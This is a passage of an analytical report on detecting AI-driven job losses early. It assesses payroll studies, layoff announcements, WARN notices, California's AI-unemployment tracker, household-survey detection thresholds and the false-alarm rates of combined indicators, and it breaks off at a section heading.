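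In Denmark, by contrast, chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation since ChatGPT's release, especially IT support and office work. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. AI may help some beginners enter an occupation while letting employers manage with fewer of them.

### Government data

Official records cover more of the workforce than the ADP data but give less detail. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses American records that match workers to employers. These records don't give occupations, so Tucker ranked each industry in each state by its exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it was stable in less exposed industries. Most of the fall came from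 fewer hires. This agrees with the ADP data, which cover only one company's clients.

The timing is harder to reconcile with AI. Hires fell immediately after ChatGPT came out, but only about 5% of American firms used AI a year later. Very few employers could have replaced beginners with it in early 2023, so the initial fall must have come from what firms expected of AI or from something else. Tucker finds that some trends shifted when the pandemic began, and attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline to monetary policy.

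Tucker's results also show how hiring rates can mislead. The rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because employment had shrunk. Suppose an industry has 1,000 young workers and hires 200 a year, a rate of 20%. If hires drop to 160, the rate falls to 16%. Once the workforce has shrunk to 800, the same 160 hires are again 20% of it, although the industry is hiring a fifth fewer young workers than before. An early-warning system should therefore track the number of hires as well as the rate.

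Anthropic looked for the same slowdown in the monthly Current Population Survey by measuring the share of people aged 22 to 25 who reported a job that they hadn't had a month earlier. A steady 2% or so started jobs each month in the occupations least exposed to AI. Entry into the most exposed occupations began to fall behind in 2024. The average entry rate for those occupations since ChatGPT's release was 14% lower than in 2022, a drop that is barely statistically significant. Workers over 25 showed no such drop.

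This survey is small and easy to misread. Respondents often report job changes inaccurately, and young people who weren't hired into exposed jobs may have stayed where they were, taken other work or gone back to school. TechInformed reports that Anthropic corrected the chart of these results, which had the labels of the two groups reversed.

EPI's *Class of 2026* instead attributes much of the weak job market for young graduates to low hiring across the economy, and notes that high-tech industries haven't had large job losses from AI. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* tested several explanations together, including falling demand for labour, a shrinking foreign-born population and rising demand for AI skills. According to Higher Ed Dive, a trade publication, demand for AI skills accounted for about a third of the rise in unemployment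 among people aged 18 to 24. As with the indices of AI hiring, though, rising demand for AI skills doesn't mean AI is replacing people.

Swedish data show a similar division. In a ProMarket article, economists using records of the whole Swedish population and 4.6 million job advertisements conclude that generative AI is changing who gets hired but isn't reducing total employment. They attribute the overall fall in vacancies to monetary policy.

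### From the young to everyone else

The word "canaries" in the Stanford paper's title implies that what happens to young workers will later happen to others. The lab's dashboard describes such groups as a possible leading indicator for the whole economy, though the researchers make no forecast. Nobody has tested the idea. Testing it would require a technology that cut entry-level hiring first, and enough later years of data to see whether older workers also lost jobs. The Stanford series begins in 2018 and contains only one such episode, which is still under way.

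In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US calculated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say firms never hired the missing workers, and that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

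The estimate of 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs depends on the trend line. White-collar employment is about 31.9 million, while the trend puts it at 33.4 million, 4.7% higher. Spread over the seven years since 2019, the gap is roughly 0.7% a year. If growth would have slowed by half that much without AI, perhaps because the workforce is ageing, then AI didn't cause about half of the shortfall. The fall of 700,000 doesn't depend on a trend, but it is measured from a date close to the end of the hiring boom. The headline estimate also isn't broken down by age, so it can't show whether losses spread from young workers to older ones.

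The Stanford data so far show little sign of such a spread. In the turnover example, a 20% cut in arrivals would shrink an older group by about 5% in three years. The estimates for workers aged 35 to 40 and over 50, though not for those aged 41 to 49, are close to zero, but their margins of error are wide enough to hide a fall of that size. The team also reports that exposed young workers are the only group for which firms have cut hiring below the level needed to replace leavers. That favours an explanation specific to beginners, such as codified knowledge, over a general freeze that has yet to reach older staff.

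Some of the other possible causes also affect only young workers. If disrupted schooling made recent graduates less prepared, or remote work made them harder to train, there would be no reason to expect older workers' employment to fall later. If AI makes experienced staff more productive, firms may employ more of them and fewer juniors. The small positive estimates for people in their forties in occupations where AI mostly assists would fit this explanation.

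A gap could also appear to spread to older workers because people age. Workers who were 22 to 25 in November 2022 were at most 29 in June 2026. If firms hired too few of them in 2023 and 2024, exposed occupations now have too few workers in their late twenties, even if no employer has cut jobs for that age group. This may be why the gap for workers aged 26 to 30 is already significant, at 7.4 points, in one of the team's two samples but not in the other.

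Age can't explain a gap among people in their early thirties, because they were already past 26 when ChatGPT came out. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports weak evidence of a similar pattern up to age 34. In the regressions, the gap at ages 31 to 34 is 1 to 3 points for the most exposed fifth, well within the margin of error. If this gap grows while employers hire fewer people in their thirties into exposed occupations, that would be the first real evidence that the losses are moving beyond beginners.

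## Layoff notices, unemployment claims and jobless rates

Layoffs appear in public announcements, legal notices, unemployment insurance claims and finally the jobless rate. These signals come so close to the job losses that they mostly help confirm earlier warnings. A firm that stops hiring but dismisses no one does not appear in the first three.

### Advance notices

The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 requires American employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of large layoffs. The law covers closures that end 50 or more jobs at a single site. It also covers layoffs at a single site of at least 500 people, or of 50 to 499 people if they make up at least a third of the staff. States publish the notices. *List of companies laying off employees in December* (Blake, 2026) reported on November 30, 2026, that more than 4,000 workers were due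 to lose their jobs in December, including 2,346 at Dreyer's Grand Ice Cream.

American employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month, and layoff notices cover only a small part of them. If a hospital with 900 staff replaced 60 clerks with software, federal law would not require notice, because the layoff would affect fewer than 500 people and less than a third of the staff. The law doesn't apply to a small accounting practice. Employers also don't have to give a reason for a layoff, so the notices can't show which layoffs involve AI.

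### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce each month and sorts them by the reason given. It began tracking AI as a reason in 2023. Employers cited AI for 54,836 cuts in 2025, according to the firm's *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026). In the first eleven months of 2026, they cited AI for 142,393 cuts, or 21% of the total, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 中财网.

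The monthly figures fluctuate. The April figures come from CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs*, and the May and October figures come from Lichtenberg (2026), *Goldman crunches the layoff math*.

| Month | Cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 142 | No figure |
| April 2026 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | About 40% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 3% |
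| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |

The count fell by 97% in the five months after May's record, so that record was not the start of a wave. A few large companies can produce such swings. In November, consumer-products firms announced 16,807 cuts, their highest monthly total since at least 2012, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. In the same month, Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. CME Group (2025) warns that the count combines immediate layoffs with distant ones, and dismissals with jobs that end when people leave. An announcement like Procter & Gamble's is more like a survey answer about plans than a record of layoffs, and firms' forecasts of AI layoffs have so far been much too high.

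Employers can have a strong incentive to credit AI. CBS News gives the example of the shoe company Allbirds, whose shares rose by about 600% after it announced a move into AI. Other cases are harder to classify. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that keeps the count, said in April that the money for these roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the jobs. A company that dismisses 500 support staff to pay for data centres could honestly cite AI, even though AI isn't doing their work.

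The count also misses jobs that AI does replace. Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Lichtenberg points out that this leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Using a model, the bank estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in AI-affected industries as of June. If the model is right, announcements capture less than half of the loss. Some employers may also prefer to give a vaguer reason. Employers cited "restructuring" for 133,611 cuts in 2025, more than twice as many as they attributed to AI, and outsiders can't tell how many of the restructuring cuts involved AI.

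Even if AI caused every job cut attributed to it in the 2026 count, the total would be about 13,000 a month, or around 1% of ordinary layoffs. A Lightcast economist told Human Resources Director that the labour data show no mass replacement of workers (*AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026).

### Bills that would make firms report

In November 2025 Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would make such disclosures compulsory. Major companies and federal agencies would have to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost*, 2025). The quarterly reports would also cover hiring, retraining and unfilled positions attributed to AI, according to MeriTalk, a news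 site on government technology. Three representatives introduced a House version on June 19, 2026 (Office of Congressman Steven Horsford, *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs*, 2026).

GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills on AI and work in the year to mid-March 2026, including this one. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. Counting unfilled positions would fill the largest gap in the existing figures, but companies would still have to decide why they had left a post empty. If reporting AI as the cause brought bad publicity, they would have a reason to blame something else.

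In a letter published in March 2026, senators asked for AI questions in the official household survey and in JOLTS, the survey of job openings and turnover (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). They also asked that JOLTS record the occupations and pay of people who join and leave each employer. The second request may prove more useful, because a hospital knows that a departing worker was a clerk but may not know whether AI was the reason it didn't replace her. The Department of Labor could also collect such data through its planned AI Workforce Research Hub, for which *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* proposes several options.

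### California's tracker

California's AI-unemployment tracker doesn't depend on employers' explanations, because it starts with the people who lost their jobs. Governor Gavin Newsom called it an early warning system, according to The Next Web (2026). Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, describe how it works:

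1. A worker who files for unemployment benefits picks her last occupation from a list.
2. The researchers give that occupation two exposure scores. One is Eloundou's. The other measures how much people used Claude for the occupation's tasks in December 2024 and January 2025.
3. They class claims as high exposure if the score is in the top quarter, low if it is in the bottom quarter, and moderate otherwise.
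4. Each month they publish the number of claims in each group, averaged over three months, with breakdowns by age, education, industry and region.

The second step loses a lot of detail. The state's claims records use the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, an old classification in which one code can cover many modern occupations. Hyman and colleagues explain in a technical appendix that they give each code the employment-weighted average score of its occupations. One code covers bookkeepers (0.80 on Eloundou's scale), stock clerks (0.18) and sports umpires (0.31). Everyone who files under it gets 0.53, above the 0.49 cut-off for high exposure. Stock clerks make up about a fifth of the workers assigned to the code. If a warehouse closed and its stock clerks filed under that code, the tracker would record a rise in high-exposure claims, although AI can do little of their work.

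The dashboard described in the California Employment Development Department's *Introducing The Nation’s First AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026) covers the past four years, so it begins at about the time of ChatGPT's release. The underlying records go back to January 2017, but the researchers leave March 2020 to January 2022 out of their charts because the pandemic surge would dwarf everything else. The remaining years contain no recession, so the records don't show how high-exposure claims behave in an ordinary recession.

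The tracker has shown no warning sign statewide. Workers in highly exposed occupations filed 27.8% of claims in 2017–19 and 30.3% in 2023–25, but the researchers found no statistically significant increase. In the October 2026 data, the average number of high-exposure claims fell by 1.3% to about 49,800 a month, within the normal range. Small changes can mislead. In the September update, for example, Hyman and colleagues reported a modest increase in high-exposure claims after seasonal adjustment, but the unadjusted average fell by 4.4%.

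### Exposed graduates

Unemployment claims rose among college graduates in California. Those with a bachelor's degree who had worked in occupations highly exposed to AI were filing roughly 13,000 claims a month in November 2022, more than 22,000 in July 2023 and about 16,000 in May 2026, still 23% above the November 2022 level. Claims from graduates in the least exposed occupations rose less. Claims from highly exposed occupations also rose by more than 50% in the San Francisco Bay Area, and they increased in the information and professional services industries.

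The timing of the peak is evidence against AI as the main cause. Few American firms used AI in 2023, and the average exposure of Bay Area claimants had started to rise several months before ChatGPT was released. Hyman and colleagues think the early rise probably reflects the end of the pandemic hiring boom. They find it harder to explain why claims were still high in 2025 and 2026, which is better evidence for an effect of AI. But a slow recovery in technology hiring could also have kept claims high, and claims in the information industry have since returned to earlier levels, according to UCLA's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tracker on AI and Job Loss* (2026).

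The researchers conclude that falling employment in exposed occupations reflects layoffs as well as slower hiring. ADP's payroll data show no rise in departures from exposed jobs, but they combine layoffs with resignations, so they are consistent with this conclusion. California also has an unusually large technology industry, so its graduates may have lost jobs that graduates elsewhere kept.

### What the tracker can detect

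To test the tracker, Hyman and colleagues chose six large employers that had publicly attributed mass layoffs between March 2024 and April 2025 to AI. They took the planned layoff dates from WARN notices. Before the layoffs, about 100 former employees of these companies filed unemployment claims each week. In the week of the layoffs, the number jumped, and a disproportionate share of claims came from highly exposed occupations. About 58% of the people laid off filed within ten weeks.

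The test shows that claims rise soon after a mass layoff, but not that the tracker can distinguish AI layoffs from others. The researchers chose the employers from a list of technology layoffs, and technology firms employ many people in occupations exposed to AI, so a layoff caused by high interest rates would have produced much the same spike.

A single layoff would also not stand out in the statewide figures. If a company dismissed 1,000 exposed workers and 58% of them filed, the three-month average would rise by about 190 claims a month (580/3), compared with a change of about 700 in October alone.

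Many people who lose work to AI never file a claim. Some find another job quickly or don't know they qualify, and self-employed workers and most new graduates aren't eligible. Fortune reports that nearly 75% of unemployed Americans did not apply for benefits in 2022. The tracker's age chart leaves out claimants aged 16 to 25 because there are too few to show a steady trend, although the downloadable data include them. The researchers found no larger rise in exposed claims among younger people, but young workers rarely claim, so this is weak evidence against the payroll studies.

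The household survey behind the jobless rate is too small to show modest changes in a single occupation, but it does count new graduates who are looking for work. Recent graduates had an unemployment rate of 5.6%, well above the overall rate, according to *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* (Zahn, May 2026).

### Publication delays

Suppose a bookkeeper in California lost her job on Friday, November 20, 2026, and filed a claim the following week. Her job loss would enter the public figures on these dates:

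| Source | Period in which she first appears | Published | Days after she lost her job |
|---|---|---|---|
| National weekly claims | Week ending November 28 | December 3 | 13 |
| California's tracker | November | December 17 | 27 |
| National jobless rate | December | January 8, 2027 | 49 |

The Department of Labor normally publishes weekly claims on the Thursday after the week ends, but the headline figure isn't broken down by occupation. The household survey asks about a single week, usually the one that includes the 12th of the month. The bookkeeper still had a job in that week of November, so the survey wouldn't count her as unemployed until December.

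Averaging slows the tracker further. If high-exposure claims jumped from 50,000 to 56,000 a month in November and stayed there, the three-month average would be 52,000 in the November data, 54,000 in the December data, due on January 14, and 56,000 in the January data. The unadjusted average was 52,200 in August, so 52,000 would look ordinary.

The jobless rate can also fall while employers cut jobs. It went from 4.1% in October to 4.0% in November, when payrolls shrank by 6,000. The two figures come from different surveys, and people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed.

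Payroll figures are more prone to large revisions than the jobless rate, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics normally revises only once a year, when it updates its seasonal adjustment. In early November, the Bureau estimated that the economy had gained 60,000 jobs in September. On December 4 it cut that estimate to 3,000, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). Anyone relying on the payroll count would have learned only in December that job growth had nearly stopped in September.

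## How large a shock must be before the data show it

Unemployed people in the monthly household survey report the job they last held, so researchers can calculate an unemployment rate for the occupations most exposed to AI. In March 2026, Anthropic's economists compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure, whose tasks people already often use Claude for, with the 30% who have no observed exposure. Unemployment had risen slightly more in the exposed group since ChatGPT's release, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

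By one estimate, the test could detect a relative rise of about 1 percentage point in unemployment among the quarter of workers most exposed to AI. This is its detection threshold, the smallest change it can distinguish from chance. That quarter is roughly 40 million people, so a 1-point rise would mean about 400,000 more of them out of work and would add only a quarter of a point to the national unemployment rate. AI could have put 200,000 office workers out of work by March without the test showing it.

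Massenkoff and McCrory also moved the cut-off for "exposed" from the top half of workers to the top 5%, looked only at workers aged 22 to 25, and replaced the survey with records of unemployment insurance claims. None of these versions of the test showed a clear effect. McCrory updated the analysis in July with newer data and again found no relative worsening, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Fortune*. Together, the results are good evidence against a large shock but provide little evidence about a small one.

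Anthropic describes two shocks that the test should catch. In a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers doubles from 3% to 6%, as the national rate did between 2007 and 2009. In the more extreme shock, employers lay off everyone in the most exposed tenth of the workforce. That tenth makes up two-fifths of the exposed quarter, so the quarter's unemployment rate rises from 3% to 43%, and the national rate rises from 4% to 13%.

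The test would miss either shock if unemployment rose equally in both groups, because it measures the gap between them. Suppose laid-off hospital clerks take restaurant jobs that other people would otherwise have had. AI would have caused the extra unemployment, but some of it would fall on the unexposed group and narrow the gap.

### What sets the threshold

Part of the threshold comes from the size of the sample. If *n* people in a group answer the survey and a share *p* of them are unemployed, the margin of error on the group's jobless rate is about

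2 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The BLS reports that each respondent now represents about 3,500 people, so the exposed quarter has about 11,400 respondents a month, about 340 of them unemployed. The margins below are rough because the survey's design is more complicated than the simple random sample the formula assumes. The jobless rates for the two smaller groups are assumptions.

| Group | Respondents | Jobless rate | Margin of error (points) |
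|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed quarter, one month | 11,400 | 3% | ±0.3 |
| Workers aged 22–25 in that quarter, one month | 840 | 6% | ±1.6 |
| A typical occupation, six months | 515 | 3% | ±1.5 |

If unemployment in a single occupation such as bookkeeping doubled from 3% to 6%, the number of unemployed respondents would rise from 15 to 31, which an analyst could easily mistake for chance.

The margins of error have widened because fewer people answer the survey. It still samples 60,000 households, as it did in 1981, although the population it covers has grown by 61%. The response rate recovered to 79% in September 2020 after the first months of the pandemic, then fell below 70% in 2024 (Atlanta Fed, 2026). Brookings puts it at 64% in November 2025, just after a government shutdown. Each respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from about 2,100 twenty years ago, which makes every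 margin of error about 29% wider (√(3,500/2,100) ≈ 1.29).

GAO's *Federal Statistics* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, found that the BLS had met its goals for precision but that low response rates put the quality of the data at risk. A larger sample wouldn't fix every such problem. If people who have just lost a job are harder to reach than others, the survey will undercount them however many households it contacts.

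Sampling error alone doesn't explain a threshold as high as 1 point. The gap between the exposed and unexposed groups has a margin of error of about half a point in any one month. Averaging over three years would shrink that to about a tenth of a point if each month brought a fresh sample. The reduction is smaller because the Census Bureau interviews each household eight times over 16 months, according to BLS's *CPS Response Rates*. But most of the remaining error probably comes from movements in the gap unrelated to AI.

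Exposed and unexposed workers are very different. Exposed workers earn 47% more on average, and 17.4% of them have graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of unexposed workers. During the pandemic, unemployment rose much more among unexposed workers, who more often work in person. A construction slump would also raise unemployment in that group, which could hide a real rise among office workers when the two groups are compared. Interviewing twice as many households would do little to fix this.

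Data from a single month are even less reliable. HRD America's *The hidden AI jobs effect in the latest labor statistics* (2026) points to a rise in unemployment among professionals in August 2026, which could be the start of a trend or just noise.

### From a threshold to a wait

The time needed to detect a shock depends on how fast it grows:

time to detection = threshold ÷ speed

If the gap between exposed and unexposed workers widens by 0.1 points a month, it takes 10 months to reach 1 point. At 0.02 points a month it takes 50 months, or more than four years.

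Published forecasts imply very different speeds. Lichtenberg reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. In the mildest version of that forecast, the national rate rises by 6 points in five years. If all the extra unemployment fell on the exposed quarter, its rate would rise four times as fast. By contrast, losing 11,000 jobs a month in AI-affected industries, as Goldman Sachs estimates, would widen the gap by less than 0.03 points a month, even if nobody who lost a job found another.

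| Shock | Growth in the gap (points a month) | Months to reach 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Slow displacement | 0.02 | 50 |
| Goldman Sachs's estimate for mid-2026 | 0.03 | About 36 |
| Steady displacement | 0.1 | 10 |
| Exposed unemployment doubles to 6% over two years | 0.125 | 8 |
| Amodei's forecast, mildest version | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Top tenth laid off over two years | 1.7 | Less than 1 |

The test would therefore take a few months to detect the shocks Amodei fears. It would also quickly detect the worst case in the scenarios Anthropic released in September 2026, where nearly 14% of workers lose their jobs to AI and fewer than half of them find new ones (NPR, 2026). It is poorly suited to detecting job losses that build up over years.

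A faster shock can be detected sooner, but in every row about 400,000 people are already out of work by then. The shock becomes detectable once the exposed group's jobless rate has risen by 1 point, which is a third of an eventual 3-point rise but only a fortieth of a 40-point rise.

The waits in the table are also too short, because when the true gap is exactly at the threshold, the estimate falls below it by chance about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, an analyst has to wait until it reaches about 1.4 points, which takes 14 months at 0.1 points a month.

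A more serious problem is that Anthropic's headline estimate averages the gap over every month since ChatGPT's release. Suppose the gap stayed at zero for the four years to November 2026 and then began to widen by 0.1 points a month. The average would not reach 1 point for another 42 months, when the gap itself would be 4.2 points. Anthropic also charts the gap over time, and the latest months of that chart would show the widening sooner. But an estimate from a few months has fewer responses behind it, so its threshold is higher. If that threshold were 1.5 points, the gap would take 15 months to reach it.

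### What payroll records add

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's payroll data from ADP cover about a hundred times as many workers as the household survey reaches in a month. In November 2022, the 25,000 firms on the lab's dashboard employed 4.6 million workers with a known occupation, including about 194,000 aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. If workers joined and left independently of one another, chance would move that count of young workers by about 0.5% either way. The household survey would include about 1,900 people from the same group, and chance would move that count by nearly 5%.

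The payroll estimates have wide margins of error. The gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed young workers is 17.9 points, give or take 7.1. The margin is wide because the estimate compares occupations, and each occupation can grow or shrink for its own reasons. Counting more programmers would measure their employment more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether that employment would have fallen without AI.

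The same division gives a rough idea of when the payroll data could first have shown the decline. The gap reached 17.9 points over the 43 months to June 2026, or 0.42 points a month. At that rate it would have passed a threshold of 7.1 points after 17 months, in April 2024, which fits SIEPR's judgment that the decline was not notable until that year. Allowing for education, the gap is 9.1 points and the threshold 10.4, so detection would take 49 months, until December 2026. Both estimates assume a steady decline and a constant threshold. Detecting the gap would not show how much of it AI caused, because young workers in exposed occupations were already losing ground to their less-exposed peers at a similar pace before ChatGPT's release.

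Anthropic's result for unemployment and Stanford's for young workers are compatible. Workers aged 22 to 25 hold about 7.4% of jobs in the payroll sample. If they also make up 7.4% of the most exposed quarter of workers, and 11% of these young workers lost their jobs and stayed unemployed, the whole group's unemployment rate would rise by about 0.8 percentage points (0.074 × 11). That is below Anthropic's detection threshold, even though the loss would be severe for those young workers.

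In practice the rise would be smaller, because many young people who can't find a first job have no previous occupation for the survey to record. Researchers can avoid this problem by classifying graduates by what they studied. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among new graduates from the majors most exposed to AI, and that their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. The household survey would count a history graduate who became a clerk instead of working in publishing as employed, so unemployment tests would miss the lower earnings.

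### False alarms

An official who finds these waits too long could act on weaker evidence. Halving Anthropic's threshold to 0.5 points would halve the wait. But if 1 point is the usual 95% margin of error, it would also raise the chance of a false alarm from about 2.5% to about 16%.

How much an alarm is worth also depends on how rare real shocks are. Take some invented numbers. Each year has a 10% chance of bringing a serious AI shock. An indicator catches 80% of the shocks, and it also raises an alarm in 20% of quiet years. In a hundred such years there would be 10 shocks, of which the indicator would catch 8, and 90 quiet years, in which it would raise 18 false alarms. Only 8 of the 26 alarms, or 31%, would be real. In general,

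share of alarms that are real = *b* × *h* / (*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

where *b* is the yearly chance of a shock, *h* the share of shocks that the indicator catches, and *f* the share of quiet years with an alarm.

The result depends heavily on *b*, the yearly chance of an AI shock, which nobody can measure because none has happened. Someone who puts *b* at 30% should give an alarm a 63% chance of being right, while someone who puts it at 2% should give the same alarm an 8% chance. This may be one reason economists who agree on the payroll figures disagree about what they mean.

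If a second indicator is as good as the first and its errors are independent, a government that acts only when both raise an alarm cuts false alarms from 20% of quiet years to 4%. Of the alarms that remain, 64% are real, but the government misses more shocks than it would with one indicator.

| Rule for acting | Shocks caught | Quiet years with an alarm | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 80% | 20% | 31% |
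| Two independent indicators, both must agree | 64% | 4% | 64% |
| Two independent indicators, either is enough | 96% | 36% | 23% |
| Two overlapping indicators, both must agree | 72% | 12% | 40% |

In the last row, the second indicator repeats 60% of the first one's false alarms and 90% of its correct ones. This is closer to reality, where agreement between two indicators adds much less evidence than it seems to.

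Many of the existing indicators use the same exposure scores. Stanford's payroll study and California's claims tracker both rank occupations by Eloundou's 2023 ratings, and Anthropic uses those ratings to decide which tasks count towards observed exposure. If the ratings rank too many technology jobs as highly exposed, a technology slump will look like an AI effect in payrolls, claims and the household survey at once.

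The indicators also all respond to the business cycle. The rise in interest rates in 2022 could have reduced postings, hiring and employment in the same occupations, so declines in all three might have a single cause. A better check on the payroll data would be a measure that doesn't depend on exposure scores, such as the one Borri and colleagues derived from firms' share prices, though it would still need testing in a downturn.

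### Combined sets of indicators

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, avoids exposure scores by tracking the occupational mix, which is the share of workers in each occupation. If AI were replacing people on a large scale, the mix should change faster than usual. A standard way to measure the change is

change in mix = ½ × Σᵢ |share of occupation *i* now − share of occupation *i* at the start|

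Suppose a town's workforce goes from 30% clerks, 40% nurses and 30% electricians to 25%, 43% and 32%. The change is ½ × (5 + 3 + 2) = 5, so 5% of workers would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix.

The lab's researchers, writing for Brookings, described the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release as broadly stable. According to Brookings' review, the mix of occupations has changed about as fast as it did after 1984, when computers spread through offices, and after 1996, when the commercial internet spread. It changed faster between 2019 and 2024 than in several earlier decades, but part of that period came before ChatGPT.

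This measure can detect a shock in occupations that nobody had rated as exposed, but it can't show whether AI, the pandemic or an ageing population moved the workers. It also misses a shock that shrinks all occupations in proportion, or one that keeps young people out of occupations whose overall size is stable. Because the formula ignores the direction of each change, sampling errors add up instead of cancelling, so the measure will tend to rise as fewer households answer the survey, even if the mix of jobs stays the same.

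The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) is the most formal attempt to combine indicators. It follows 12 measures of whether AI is transforming the economy. Several come from a 2021 paper by the economist William Nordhaus on how to recognise explosive growth driven by machines. They include productivity growth, real interest rates, electricity generation and the share of income that goes to owners of capital.

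The lab classifies each measure in four steps:

1. It fits a trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997.
2. It simulates many possible paths after 2019, all centred on the trend's 2010 level.
3. It compares the latest one-year average with the simulated ones.
4. A value above 95% of the simulations counts as strong evidence of transformation, one between the 80th and 95th percentiles as mild evidence, and one at or below the 20th as contradictory evidence. Anything else is neutral.

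In the July 1, 2026 update, six measures were neutral, four showed mild evidence of transformation, and two showed strong evidence. The lab saw no decisive evidence.

These cut-offs make some false alarms likely. If nothing had changed, each of the 12 measures would still have a 20% chance of showing mild or strong evidence, so two or three would do so on average. If the measures were also independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one "strong" result (1 − 0.95¹²) and about a 2% chance of at least six showing mild or strong evidence.

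The measures aren't independent, and the method favours some of them. Two concern the value of software and research, and a third, the share of equipment used to process information, would rise in the same investment boom. The two measures with strong evidence are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in firms' assets. The lab notes that both are continuing long upward trends. Because it compares them with their 2010 level, a trend that merely continues can qualify as strong evidence. The lab chose this baseline deliberately because it considers a persistent trend to be evidence, but such a trend can't show that AI has changed anything.

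None of the 12 measures counts jobs, vacancies or unemployed people, and the lab says it prefers direct measures of economic impact to more speculative leading ones. If hospitals replaced their clerks with software that was only slightly cheaper, the clerks would lose their jobs but growth and productivity would barely move. Tan's combined index for Australia is a better model for a warning system because all its parts concern the labour market. It beat simple forecasts of unemployment for longer than job advertisements alone did. An AI version would need measures of the occupations exposed to AI, and several more years of data to show how often it raised a false alarm.

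## How much lead time policymakers would get

The time a warning gives a government depends on how soon someone publishes the evidence and how long help takes to arrange. The four years since ChatGPT's release show when the evidence was published, and earlier crises show how long governments took to act.

### The present episode, dated

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Eloundou's team published its exposure scores in March 2023. Employment losses among young workers in exposed occupations probably became large enough to detect around April 2024, but the Stanford team first reported them in August 2025. California opened its claims tracker ten months later, in late June 2026 (Moon, 2026, *California launches tracker for AI-related job losses*).

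| Indicator | Event | First public evidence | Delay | Delay for a routine update now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure scores | ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | Eloundou's scores, March 2023 | 4 months | Weeks |
| Usage logs | People start using chatbots, November 2022 | Anthropic's first release, February 2025 | 27 months | 1–3 months |
| Surveys of firms | Texas executives answer questions, May 2026 | Dallas Fed results, May 2026 | 6 days | 6 days |
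| Job postings | Texas postings for exposed jobs down 5%, end of 2023 | Dodini and Smith, September 2026 | 33 months | Days for raw counts |
| Entry-level employment | Decline large enough to detect, about April 2024 | Stanford study, August 2025 | 16 months | 1–2 months |
| Claims by exposure | Peak in exposed graduates' claims, July 2023 | California's tracker, June 2026 | 35 months | 2–4 weeks |

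Most of the data already existed, so the long delays came from waiting for someone to analyze it. ADP had the payroll records all along, and Lightcast had counted the December 2023 postings within days, but nobody had sorted them by exposure to AI and published the result. The Stanford lab and California now do this every month, so they should report the next change much sooner.

Some official sources are slower. In September 2026, the Census Bureau released hiring figures from its linked employer and worker records for the second quarter of 2025, which had ended nearly 15 months earlier, according to Newsroom America. Newsroom America also reported that month that the Bureau of Labor Statistics is moving its state job openings figures from monthly to annual releases.

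### Why nobody can measure the lead time yet

Lead time ends when the harm occurs, and general displacement has not occurred. A task force convened by the chipmaker Nvidia and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a technology policy group, concluded in December 2026 that AI had not caused mass unemployment (SCSP's *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*).

If general displacement began this month, the Stanford paper would have preceded it by about 15 months. Even that lead time is debatable, because a warning has to be credible and economists still disagree about what caused young workers' job losses. The paper came about 16 months too late for young workers, whose losses were already large enough to detect. If general displacement never begins, the paper was a false alarm about the wider workforce, regardless of what it showed about them.

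### How long governments take to deliver help

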